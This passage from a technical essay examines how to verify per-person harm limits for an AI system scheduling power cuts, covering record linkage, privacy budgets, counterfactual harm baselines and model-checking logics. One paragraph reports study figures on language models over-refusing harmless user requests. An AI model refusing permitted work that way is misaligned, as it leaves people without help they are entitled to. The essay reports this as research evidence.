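The missed matches are also concentrated among people who matter for checking per-person harm bounds. In a third of them, sex and date of birth agreed, but both the NHS number and the postcode differed or were missing. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* found a similar pattern among 3,058 people whom its method failed to link correctly. Postcodes disagreed completely for 75.0% of them and surnames for 64.7%. Movers are hard to link, and their risk builds up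 across two addresses. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues also found that the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times higher for Black patients than for White patients, so a promise that relied on such records would fail more often for some groups than for others.

If 10,000 of the region's 100,000 users of powered medical devices move house each year, a miss rate of 4.1% would give about 410 of them a fresh allowance. Better methods would reduce that number. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* linked health records to the 2011 UK census with a series of keys, including one without the postcode so that people who had moved could still be matched. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reduced missed matches in the English hospital data by adding a probabilistic step. The choice of threshold can matter even more.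 *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* tested a tool on patients shared between health centres. The tool found 30.6% of the matches at the strictest threshold and 96.8% at the loosest.

A harm register should use a loose setting, provided that merged records keep everybody's medical details, because most false merges then cause only some unnecessary caution. Some splits will remain. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports a very accurate linkage of mothers to babies that still missed 1.3% of true matches. The same rate would split the records of 130 of the 10,000 movers. The operator can protect these people by starting every unexplained new record at ε instead of zero and allowing no cuts until somebody establishes the person's history.

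### Dose registers and privacy budgets

Occupational radiation protection avoids the problem with meters by attaching the meter to the person. A worker wears a dosemeter, a laboratory reads it at regular intervals, and a register adds up the readings under the worker's name. Canada's National Dose Registry collects these readings from employers across the country. Registers matter most for contractors who move between sites. A welder who receives 12 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) at each of two plants in one year is within a yearly limit of 20 at each plant but over it in total. In Britain such workers carry a radiation passbook, so that each site can see the dose they have already received. The closest equivalent for power cuts would be a ventilator that stays with the patient and logs each loss of mains power.

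Differential privacy offers a version with a proof. It limits what anyone can learn about a person from published statistics by requiring that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. Each new analysis of the same data adds to the privacy loss, much as each cut adds to the risk. For each analysis, the standard method assigns everyone the largest loss it could cause anyone, which is like assuming that every resident goes through K cuts. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, keep a separate total for each person instead.

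Before analysis t, their algorithm calculates ρ_t for each person, an upper bound on that person's loss. The loss is a Rényi divergence, which measures how far the distribution of results shifts when the person's data are removed. The algorithm runs the analysis only on people whose running total, including ρ_t, stays within a budget B. If the analysis publishes a sum with random Gaussian noise of variance σ², someone who contributes the value q has a loss of αq²/(2σ²), where α is a parameter of the divergence. A person who contributes zero has no loss and remains available for later analyses.

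The proof is difficult because each analysis may depend on earlier results, which makes the losses random. Feldman and Zrnic take the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far with and without the person's data, raise it to the power α, and multiply it by exp(−(α − 1)(ρ_1 + … + ρ_t)). This product starts at 1, and they show that its expected value never rises from one analysis to the next, so the expected value ends at 1 or below. Since the person's total loss never exceeds B, the overall divergence can't exceed B either. The guarantee depends on sound accounting of each individual's loss, a condition that *S-BDT* (2023) includes when it uses the filter to train decision trees.

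The scheduler's running-total rule has the same structure, but it is harder to apply to a grid. An analyst can protect one person from further privacy loss by dropping them from the dataset, but a scheduler that cuts power to whole districts cannot spare one resident without sparing the neighbours, unless the operator supplies a generator. A spared resident may still be harmed if a cut closes a nearby clinic, so the total has to include indirect risks. People can also use up their allowances. If each of 10 million people is allowed ten cuts a year, the total is 100 million person-cuts, and no schedule could keep everyone within their allowance in a shortage that required more. Feldman and Zrnic likewise expect few people to remain in the analysis after enough rounds.

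Their guarantee also depends on what counts as one entry in the dataset, because it hides only what that entry contains, which could be a single event, such as one hospital visit, or a user's whole history. In one of their examples, each user is a single entry with a value for every day, so the filter adds up that user's losses over time. If each visit were a separate entry, a person with 50 visits would have 50 budgets, and in the basic form of differential privacy the combined loss could be 50 times the stated one. Similarly, a limit on each power cut is an event-level guarantee, but the operator has promised a user-level one.

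## Choosing which facts about each person the model records

A resident's running total adds up the risks of individual cuts, and the model needs facts about the resident to calculate those risks. The model is missing a variable if two people with identical recorded facts could face different probabilities of harm under the same policy. Its figure for such people is then an average of their different probabilities.

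Suppose the model records only age, district and type of home, and 10,000 residents have identical entries. Their average added risk is 8 in a million, so the group meets the limit of 10 in a million. But all of that risk falls on two residents who use ventilators at home. Each has an added risk of 4%, which is 4,000 times the limit. A verifier could correctly prove that the bound holds in this model, but the proof would not protect those two residents.

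Like any cap on a total, a cap on the average would even allow one person to bear the group's entire risk, which is 8% here. Adding one variable, whether a resident uses a ventilator, reveals the problem.

A model doesn't fail the test just because two people have different outcomes. Two equally healthy neighbours may have the same probability of falling on the dark stairs, even if only one of them falls. With enough detail, such as the exact second at which somebody will step onto the stairs, every probability would become 0 or 1 and no model would pass. A sensible limit is to count only facts that already hold when the scheduler decides and that somebody could find out by then. How well such facts predict what happens to an individual is an empirical question.

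The answer also depends on the policy. If no cut lasts longer than an hour and every battery has time to recharge fully before the next cut, a 90-minute battery is as good as an eight-hour one, and the model can ignore battery life. If the scheduler may choose two-hour cuts, or several short cuts in quick succession, the model must include battery life. The model therefore has to pass the test under every schedule the scheduler could choose, because optimisation won't steer the schedule away from a danger that the model doesn't represent.

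### Six kinds of fact

| Role | In the power-cut case | What the model overlooks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Present welfare | Current illness or injury | A patient who came home from surgery yesterday |
| Exposure | Where the resident is during each cut | A cut at work or at a relative's house |
| Vulnerability | Dependence on a ventilator or a lift | The two people at 4% |
| Protection | A backup battery or generator | The difference between 90 minutes and eight hours of reserve |
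| Accumulated exposure | The year's running total, and the battery's current charge | Two one-hour cuts ten minutes apart, which drain a 90-minute battery |
| Links to other people | A carer who lives in another district | A cut that traps the carer in a lift |

The model doesn't always need to record these facts separately. For example, the longest power cut a resident can safely sit through accounts for both their medical device and its battery. If the danger depends only on that limit, two residents with the same limit have the same risk, whatever their diagnoses.

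### Evidence from language models

Studies of chatbot advice have run something close to this test by holding an answer fixed and changing only the information the judge has about the person receiving it. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For users of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge without a profile scores answers as if the user were average.

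Those users were hypothetical, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) repeated the comparison on real conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 health conversations from 427 users, the user had disclosed enough earlier to build a profile. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it, and this share was nearly the same in all four countries. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of those that had looked high-risk became low-risk. Fitness advice changed most. It had looked like one of the safest topics, but its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

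These scores are a language model's ratings, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not observe anyone's health afterwards. Nobody can convert a score of 3 out of 7 into a probability to compare with ε. The studies are good evidence that the same action carries different risks for different people, but they don't establish which facts would be enough for a per-person bound.

Language models give safer answers when they have facts about the user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven domains, including health, finance and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with ten facts about the user, such as age, profession, emotional state and any history of self-harm. Six models, including GPT-4o, averaged 2.79 out of 5 without these facts and 4.00 with them. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because one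 of the three criteria is how well the answer fits the user.

When a model lacks relevant facts about a user, it usually answers without requesting them. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept images, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios. In one, a user shares a picture of baklava without mentioning a nut allergy. The models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases, and without the user's profile, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any domain.

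Recording a fact about a person is useful only if the model connects it with the harm. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that were given the user's profile. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 157 profiles, each a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,936 instructions, of which 1,507 are harmless from most people but dangerous from a user with the given profile, such as a request to order beer from someone who is pregnant. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the dangerous instructions, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the remedy is still instructive. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet first had to list what it should avoid for the user, its refusal rate rose to 83.5%. A world model can fail in the same way if it stores each resident's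 battery life but calculates the risk of a power cut without using it.

### When a fact is unknown

When a fact about a person is missing, the operator can measure it, assume its worst value, or leave it unspecified and require the bound to hold for every possible value.

Collecting facts about people takes time and tries their patience, so it helps to ask only for the facts that matter. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which of the ten facts to ask for and waits to answer until it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77. Sun and colleagues propose a monitor that detects when an input probably needs more context, so the system can ask before it answers.

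Measurements also go out of date. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers assistants that reuse old health advice after pregnancy, ageing or a new illness has changed the risk. In one scenario, a user whose migraines have always responded to ibuprofen has just started taking warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous. Similarly, a ventilator battery that lasted 90 minutes when new may last only 50 after a few years. Each recorded fact therefore needs an expiry date, after which the model treats it as unknown.

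Assuming the worst value works well for battery life, because shorter battery life is never safer. It works less well when the worst value depends on the action. Suppose a resident works either days or nights, and the operator doesn't know which. A cut adds 2 in a million to the resident's risk if they are at home and nothing if they are at work. The schedule contains four daytime cuts and four at night. If the operator assumes the worst for each cut separately, it counts the resident as at home for all eight, which is impossible for someone who keeps to one shift. The total is then 16 in a million, and the schedule fails.

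Leaving the shift unspecified avoids this impossible combination. Let B be the set of possible values of the unknown fact and p_i(π, b) the resident's risk under policy π if the value is b. The requirement is

p_i(π, b) ≤ ε for every b in B.

A day worker is at home for the four night cuts and a night worker for the four daytime ones, so the total risk is 8 in a million either way and the schedule passes. If all eight cuts came during the day, the requirement would correctly reject the schedule, because a night worker would run a risk of 16 in a million. Averaging over a 50:50 guess about the shift would instead give 8 in a million, and the schedule would pass.

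Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour, which they call *nondeterminism*. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and say that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. Instead, the world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour profile, which is a combination of one behaviour per person. A resident's risk depends on other people's behaviour because the neighbours' demand helps determine when the cuts come. There are far too many profiles to list, so the verifier needs an argument that finds the worst one directly.

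The larger the set B is, the more schedules the scheduler has to reject. For example, if the shift worker can swap shifts at will, B includes a pattern in which they are at home for all eight cuts, so the schedule no longer passes.

Not knowing about batteries would restrict the operator far more. Suppose the operator knows who the region's 100,000 users of powered medical devices are but not which devices they have, and assumes that each is on a ventilator with a 90-minute battery. The region has 10,000 districts, so each contains ten such users on average. If they are scattered at random, only about one district in 22,000 has none, and the operator could hardly schedule a two-hour cut anywhere. If it checked the devices and found only 50 such ventilators, at least 9,950 districts would remain available.

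Language models too can refuse harmless instructions along with dangerous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model that In and colleagues tested, carried out only 69.5% of the instructions that were harmless for the user in question. Llama 3.1 70B carried out 94.9% of them but refused only 18.4% of the dangerous ones.

### Privacy, classes and declarations

Measuring keeps the most districts available, but it creates a file of who is ill, where they live and how long they can survive without mains power. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that safeguards based on personal profiles could enable surveillance, and suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Similarly, a ventilator could store the patient's data locally and send the operator only the length of the longest power cut it can run through.

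In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) separates its data on people who use powered medical devices by level of detail. HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography* gives the public totals for each area, down to the postal ZIP code, without names. A restricted HHS dataset (2021) gives public health authorities totals by type of device. Totals are of limited use in an emergency, and HHS added another dataset for contacting people because authorities had lacked timely information on which individuals were at risk. Route Fifty's *How Hurricane Responders Track People Whose Lives Depend on Power* (2017) describes a case in Houston where officials needed to reach individuals. Responders found live current in standing water, and Texas officials used the federal data to contact everyone in the neighbourhood with a powered medical device before having the power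 switched off. But the data come from Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, so a ventilator user with only private insurance would not appear.

A scheduler that cuts power to whole districts could plan a single cut without names. The model has to record that someone in the district can't go two hours without power, but not who. A person's yearly total is harder, because the model has to keep track of that person when they move.

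Another option is to record a coarse class instead of the underlying facts, which can also save computation. Texas has two such classes for households, "critical care" and "chronic condition". A physician fills in the application, and the utility decides which class applies. The Texas Legislature defines a critical care customer as one whose home has a permanent resident who depends on an electric medical device to stay alive. The definition does not account for how long the device's battery lasts, and because the class belongs to the customer's account, it misses a patient who is staying with relatives for two weeks. Critical care status brings advance notice of interruptions and some protection against disconnection, but it does not guarantee supply. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024) states that customers who can't do without electricity must arrange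 their own backup.

For a per-person bound, the model has to assign everyone in a class the risk of its most vulnerable possible member. Assigning the average would bring back the problem of the two people at 4%. A class such as "can sit through a two-hour cut" is therefore more useful to the operator than a diagnosis, and reveals less. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice with film recommendations in *SafeCRS*. They grouped more than 200 content warnings into 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore, because finer divisions would have left too few examples of each. To score a film for a sensitivity, they take a weighted average over five broad categories of content. But if the film contains a specific trigger, such as needles or the death of an animal, they set the score to its maximum, so the average can't dilute the thing the viewer needs to avoid.

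The operator could also let residents declare their own class. Kempermann and colleagues asked chatbot users which of 14 facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which mattered most for safe advice. People seem to know what is relevant, since for health questions the users' top five and the professionals' top five shared 4.5 facts on average. But even when prompts included five facts, scores for answers to highly vulnerable users rose only from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. A short form may therefore miss a lot of relevant information.

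Declaring a vulnerability can also disadvantage the person who declares it. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents harmless tasks with no information about the user, with a bland biography, or with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2's average score was 62.3% with no information, 55.7% with the biography and 51.9% with the disclosure. Most of the drop came from the biography, but people who expect worse service after disclosing a vulnerability have a reason not to disclose it.

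Whom the promise covers then depends on the default for people who declare nothing. If the model records them as healthy, an undeclared ventilator user has no protection. If it records them as ventilator users, the operator can hardly cut anyone off until almost all of the 10 million residents have replied.

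## Choosing the baseline against which each person's harm is measured

The operator has promised to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anybody's yearly risk. Even with the right facts about every resident, nobody can work out how much risk the scheduler adds without knowing what would have happened if it weren't used. The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, uses the same comparison, holding that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it.

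A structural causal model gives "would have been" a precise meaning. It consists of observable variables, an equation that computes each of them from its direct causes, and noise variables that stand for everything the equations leave out. Once the noise values are set, the equations determine the rest. Suppose a power cut injures a ventilator user whenever its length L exceeds the battery life B, and B counts as noise because nobody has measured it. If B is 90 minutes, a 120-minute cut injures the patient. To find out what a 60-minute cut would have done, we replace the equation for L with L = 60, keep B at 90 and solve again, and we find that the patient is unhurt. Replacing an equation this way is an intervention, and the outcome it gives for the same noise is a counterfactual.

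Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a definition of harm on such models. They pick a default action and define the harm to a person as

max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)),

where U measures how well off the person is and both outcomes share the same noise. Because the noise is usually unknown, they average over its possible values. If the only outcomes are "injured" and "unhurt", this average is the probability that the action injures someone who would have been unhurt under the default. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use the same formula for the harm that an AI system believes its own decisions cause.

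### One disease, two treatments

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In their model, patients vary in three independent hidden traits. Half are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Resistance makes no difference to robust patients, so the model has six types of patient.

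| Type of patient | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | Dies | Dies | Lives |
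| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Both treatments have a death rate of 20%, so a doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either. But if the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who are robust and allergic (0.5 × 0.2), because they would have lived untreated.

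Beckers and colleagues analyse the same example and arrive at 16% and 20%. They compare a person's outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. If an action causes outcome o, where a different action would have caused o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

Here u(o) is how well off the person actually is, u(o′) is how well off they would have been under the alternative, and d is the default, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm is used. In the paper's example, a waiter serves a $100 meal where a 20% tip is customary. His utility is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and tips $1. The most she could have given is worth 0.05, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would be harmless, although the waiter would prefer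 all $30.

"Causes" also has a technical meaning here. Under the ordinary test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion, *actual causation*, which lets one hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the action.

They set d at the utility of a cured patient, so every death that a treatment causes counts as harm. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four in five would have lived with treatment 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, so treatment 1 did not cause their deaths. Treatment 2, however, would have killed that 4% before the disease could. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them and remove treatment 2, they live. Treatment 2 therefore causes the deaths of all 20% who die after it.

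### When doing nothing is the default

Beckers and colleagues call using no treatment as the default highly problematic, because a doctor who treats nobody would then count as harming nobody, even though half the patients die.

One reply is that avoiding harm need not be the doctor's only aim. Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility, multiplied by a weight λ for the degree of harm aversion, rather than forbidding it. If survival is worth 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a doctor without access to treatment 1 should still give treatment 2 as long as λ is below 3.

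That reply weakens as λ grows, and Richens and colleagues consider large values appropriate in medicine. They tested λ = 100 on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials and a default dose of zero. Symptoms improved most on average at 19.3 mg a day, and harm aversion lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, the benefit hardly changes but the harm still rises steeply, so a somewhat lower dose can remove 90% of the expected harm for 2% less effect, or half of the harm for 0.2% less. These results depend on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have fared without the drug, but they are a good reason to count harm separately. However, with λ = 100 in the treatment example, the doctor would let half the patients die rather than give treatment 2.

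A per-person limit is stricter than any λ, because no amount of benefit can justify exceeding it. With such a limit, the better reply is to change the default. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question. They would compare a negligent doctor with one who gave treatment 1 if clinical guidelines required it. By that standard, withholding treatment harms the 30% of patients who die untreated but would have lived with treatment 1. Withholding also counts as harmful under the default utility that Beckers and colleagues choose, since 46% of patients die untreated but would have lived with one treatment or the other.

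Changing the default creates a different problem, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. If the default is whatever the guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them never harms anyone, even a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no drug. They also object to the 16% figure because treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. In their view, it only benefits some patients less than treatment 2 would have.

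The same objection is stronger for the power cuts. Almost any resident injured by a cut would have been safe if the scheduler had cut off another district instead. Measuring each resident's harm against the schedule best for that resident is therefore almost the same as measuring everyone's harm against no cuts at all, which no schedule can achieve in a shortage.

### Four baselines for the power cuts

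For example, a resident called Ines has a ventilator with a battery that lasts 90 minutes. One January evening the scheduler cuts power to her district from six to eight, and she suffers brain damage. The old rotation rule would have cut it from seven to nine.

| Baseline | How Ines fares under it | Does the scheduler harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts at all | She stays well | Yes |
| The old rotation rule | She suffers the same injury an hour later | No |
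| Her present welfare | She is as well as she was that morning | Yes |
| A guaranteed minimum: no cut lasts more than two hours | The cut is within the guarantee | No |

A baseline of **no cuts at all** would require the model to include power stations that don't exist, because the cuts happen when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. If "no cuts" instead means that the controller does nothing, the overloaded grid may collapse, and almost any schedule of cuts is harmless compared with a regional blackout. The sample specification in ARIA's original thesis, which compares the AI controller with one that does nothing, would have this problem in a shortage.

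**The old rotation rule** is easier to work with because a computer can run it on this year's weather and demand. It also fits the operator's promise, which was about what the new scheduler adds. But this baseline preserves whatever was wrong before. If the old rule exposed Ines to a 1% risk every year, the new scheduler may do the same indefinitely. Residents who share a power line with a hospital may never have had a cut, so giving them a share of the cuts would count as added risk.

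**Present welfare** as a baseline depends on when it is measured. If last year's electricity cuts left someone with a lasting injury, this year's baseline starts from the injury. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which such a shift reverses which option is less harmful. A patient can stay on medication that gives a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that restores full health (a utility of 1) but is fatal with a small probability p. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of only p. If the patient is used to life on the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p. People's health also declines for reasons unrelated to the cuts, so this baseline needs a test of causation to identify the declines the cuts cause.

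**A guaranteed minimum** corresponds most closely to the default utility d. The operator can check it without working out what would otherwise have happened. But the result depends on how the operator words the guarantee. If the guarantee were that nobody's medical device would run out of power, the scheduler would have harmed Ines. A minimum also doesn't protect people who lose a great deal without falling below it. If no available schedule could lift someone to the minimum, the term min(d, u(o′)) measures their harm from the best level they could have reached.

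None of this settles which baseline is right. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats disagreement about the default as legitimate, and notes that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. For the operator's promise, the rotation rule combined with a guaranteed minimum seems best. The rule keeps the new scheduler from making anyone's prospects much worse than before, and the minimum protects people like Ines whom the old system already put in danger.

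Her family may still feel that the six o'clock cut injured her, whatever would have happened at seven. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*. Beckers and colleagues discuss Batman, who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. Under actual causation the heart attack harms him, because the analysis can hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by ignoring some causal paths, such as the one by which the earlier cut prevents the later one, but Beckers and colleagues object that this approach gives no principle for choosing the paths. The time needed to check actual causation can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. The operator probably needs actual causation to decide whom to compensate, but not to limit the harm that the new scheduler adds.

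### Two meanings of "adds"

Even with the baseline settled, "adds at most ε" can refer to two different quantities. The *risk increase* is a resident's probability of serious harm with the scheduler minus the same resident's probability under the baseline. The probability of *counterfactual harm* is the chance that the resident comes to harm with the scheduler and would not have done so under the baseline. A theorem by Richens and colleagues connects them. For a yes-or-no outcome it gives

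risk increase = P(harm only with the scheduler) − P(harm only under the baseline).

Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 saves 40% of patients and kills another 10% who would have lived. It therefore lowers the risk of death by 30 percentage points but causes counterfactual harm to 10% of patients.

Similarly, suppose the rotation rule gives a resident one dangerous cut at night and the scheduler moves it to the afternoon. Either cut would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a bad fall, for unrelated reasons. The risk increase is zero, but the probability of counterfactual harm is almost 1 in 10,000, about ten times the limit. A cap on counterfactual harm also caps the risk increase, because the second term in the formula can only lower the risk increase.

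The stricter reading may be too strict for everyday accidents. A cut that delays a drive to work by a minute may prevent one crash and make another possible. If the new schedule completely reshuffled such accidents, a resident with the average yearly risk of 1% would have a 1% × 99% = 0.99% probability of counterfactual harm. That is 990 times ε, even though their total risk would be unchanged. The operator's wording is about adding to a risk, so it fits the risk increase better. A promise to hurt nobody who would otherwise have been safe would need the stricter reading. It would also need a model of how the same person's outcomes under the two schedules are related, which separate data on each schedule cannot provide.

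### Running two copies of the model

To check either quantity, a verifier can use two copies of the world model that start on 1 January with the same residents. The AI system schedules the power cuts in one copy, and the rotation rule schedules them in the other, which is the baseline. Both copies receive the same random inputs, such as the weather, transformer faults and the condition of each battery. Persistent labels match each resident in one copy with the same resident in the other, even if the two live in different districts by June. A child conceived only because of a particular power cut has no counterpart in the baseline copy, so harm to that child can be measured only against a guaranteed minimum. For counterfactual harm, the event H_i is that person i comes to harm in the AI copy but not in the baseline copy.

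Richens and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can be measured directly in a simulation because the noise is known. Both copies need the same random inputs, and modellers usually try to provide them by starting both runs from the same seed, which makes the computer generate the same sequence of random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) uses a simulated vaccination campaign to explain why this fails. Once one infection differs between the runs, later events such as recovery times and onward infections receive different numbers from the sequence. In the power-cut model, a single extra ambulance call could shift the numbers for everything that follows. Everyday accidents would then be unrelated across the two copies, and the measured counterfactual harm would be up to 0.99% for residents whom the new schedule hardly affects.

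The remedy is to compute each random number from a key that identifies the event, such as "resident 4,031, road accident, 3 March". An accident that has nothing to do with the cuts then happens in both copies or in neither. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) aligned the random numbers in three disease and health models so that an individual's outcome could differ only because of real effects of an intervention. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The alignment is still an assumption about which chance events would have happened anyway, so it can be wrong even when the program runs correctly.

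### Logics that compare runs

Most specifications for software and machines concern one run at a time. For example, we can check that no cut lasts longer than two hours by looking at what the scheduler did. But one run is not enough to check whether a resident would have been safe under the rotation rule. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs a *hyperproperty*, a term that *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) credits to Clarkson and Schneider. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about objectives that score only what actually happens. Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in the environment after which maximising the objective can lead to needless harm, meaning more harm than another action would cause, with no gain in utility.

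Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extend PCTL, a standard language for statements about the probability of reaching a given state. PCTL can refer to only one run at a time, whereas HyperPCTL can name several starting states and compare the probabilities that follow from each. One of their uses for it is computer security, where the probability of each visible output should not depend on a secret input. For the power cuts, let σ be a starting state with the AI system in charge and σ′ the same state with the rotation rule in charge. The limit on the risk increase for person i is

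P(◇ harmed_i from σ) − P(◇ harmed_i from σ′) ≤ ε,

where ◇ means "at some time during the year".

HyperPCTL also evaluates its formulas by placing copies of the model side by side, but the copies draw their random events independently. Independent draws don't affect the risk increase, since each probability in the formula concerns only one copy, but they would give the wrong answer for counterfactual harm, for the same reason as the misaligned random numbers. To check counterfactual harm, the modeller therefore has to build a single model that contains both copies and their shared random inputs. In that model, H_i is an ordinary event, and ordinary PCTL can express the limit.

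Pairing the copies squares the number of states. Even with only one yes-or-no variable per resident, the 2^10,000,000 states become 2^20,000,000. The checking algorithm for HyperPCTL takes time polynomial in the number of states, so it is impractical at this size. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) samples runs instead, using HyperPCTL*, a more expressive relative of HyperPCTL.

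*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) translates a model of decisions and random events into a structural causal model, so the policies being compared share the same noise from the start. Its logic, PCFTL, can express what would have happened under a different policy, and can also start from a run that has already happened. Given the record of the January evening on which Ines was injured, PCFTL could be used to query the probability that she would have escaped injury under the rotation rule.

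## Bounding harm when the baseline outcome is never observed

Two copies of a world model can show how the same resident fares under both schedules. In the real region, each resident lives through a given year only once, under either the AI system's schedule or the rotation rule's. Data can show how often people are harmed under each schedule, but not how often a person harmed under one would have been safe under the other. Alternating the schedules from week to week wouldn't reveal this either, because no two weeks are alike and a resident who dies in the first week can't be observed in the second.

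Even an experiment with unlimited data may not reveal how many people a change harms. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version may make no difference to anybody, or it may lead every user who would not have clicked on the old version to click and stop every user who would have. The results would be the same in both cases.

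### The range that the data allow

Kallus works out how much can be learned from the data when the outcome is either good or bad. Among people with identical recorded facts, let μ0 be the chance of a good outcome under the baseline and μ1 the chance with the AI system. A person is harmed if their outcome would have been good under the baseline, which has probability μ0, and is bad with the AI system, which has probability 1 − μ1.

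Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer of them happens, so the harmed share is at most the smaller of μ0 and 1 − μ1. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess, which is μ0 + (1 − μ1) − 1 = μ0 − μ1. Therefore

max(μ0 − μ1, 0) ≤ harmed share ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Averaging each bound over everyone's recorded facts gives the range for the whole population. Kallus proves that this range is sharp, meaning that every value in it is consistent with the data, so no analysis of the same data can narrow it.

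The lower end is the risk increase, or zero if the risk has fallen. Limiting the risk increase therefore limits counterfactual harm only in the best case the data allow.

On the website, μ0 and μ1 are both 0.5, so the change may harm anywhere from 0 to 50% of users. For the power cuts, suppose that residents have a 99% chance of getting through the year without serious harm under either schedule. The scheduler may then harm between 0 and 1% of them, and 1% is 1,000 times the operator's limit. At 1%, the scheduler would harm 100,000 residents who would have been safe under the rotation rule and protect 100,000 others who would have been harmed, so the yearly casualty figures would not change.

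For people with the same recorded facts, the width of the range is the smallest of μ0, 1 − μ0, μ1 and 1 − μ1. The width is zero only if the facts predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the two schedules. For the width to be below ε, the facts would have to predict the outcome under one of the schedules with an error of less than 1 in 100,000.

### Job counselling in France

Recorded facts about people can show that a change harms some of them even when its average effect is positive. Kallus applied the bounds to a large French experiment with unemployed people, who received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. A good outcome was finding work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well make the change, especially if it also saved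 money.

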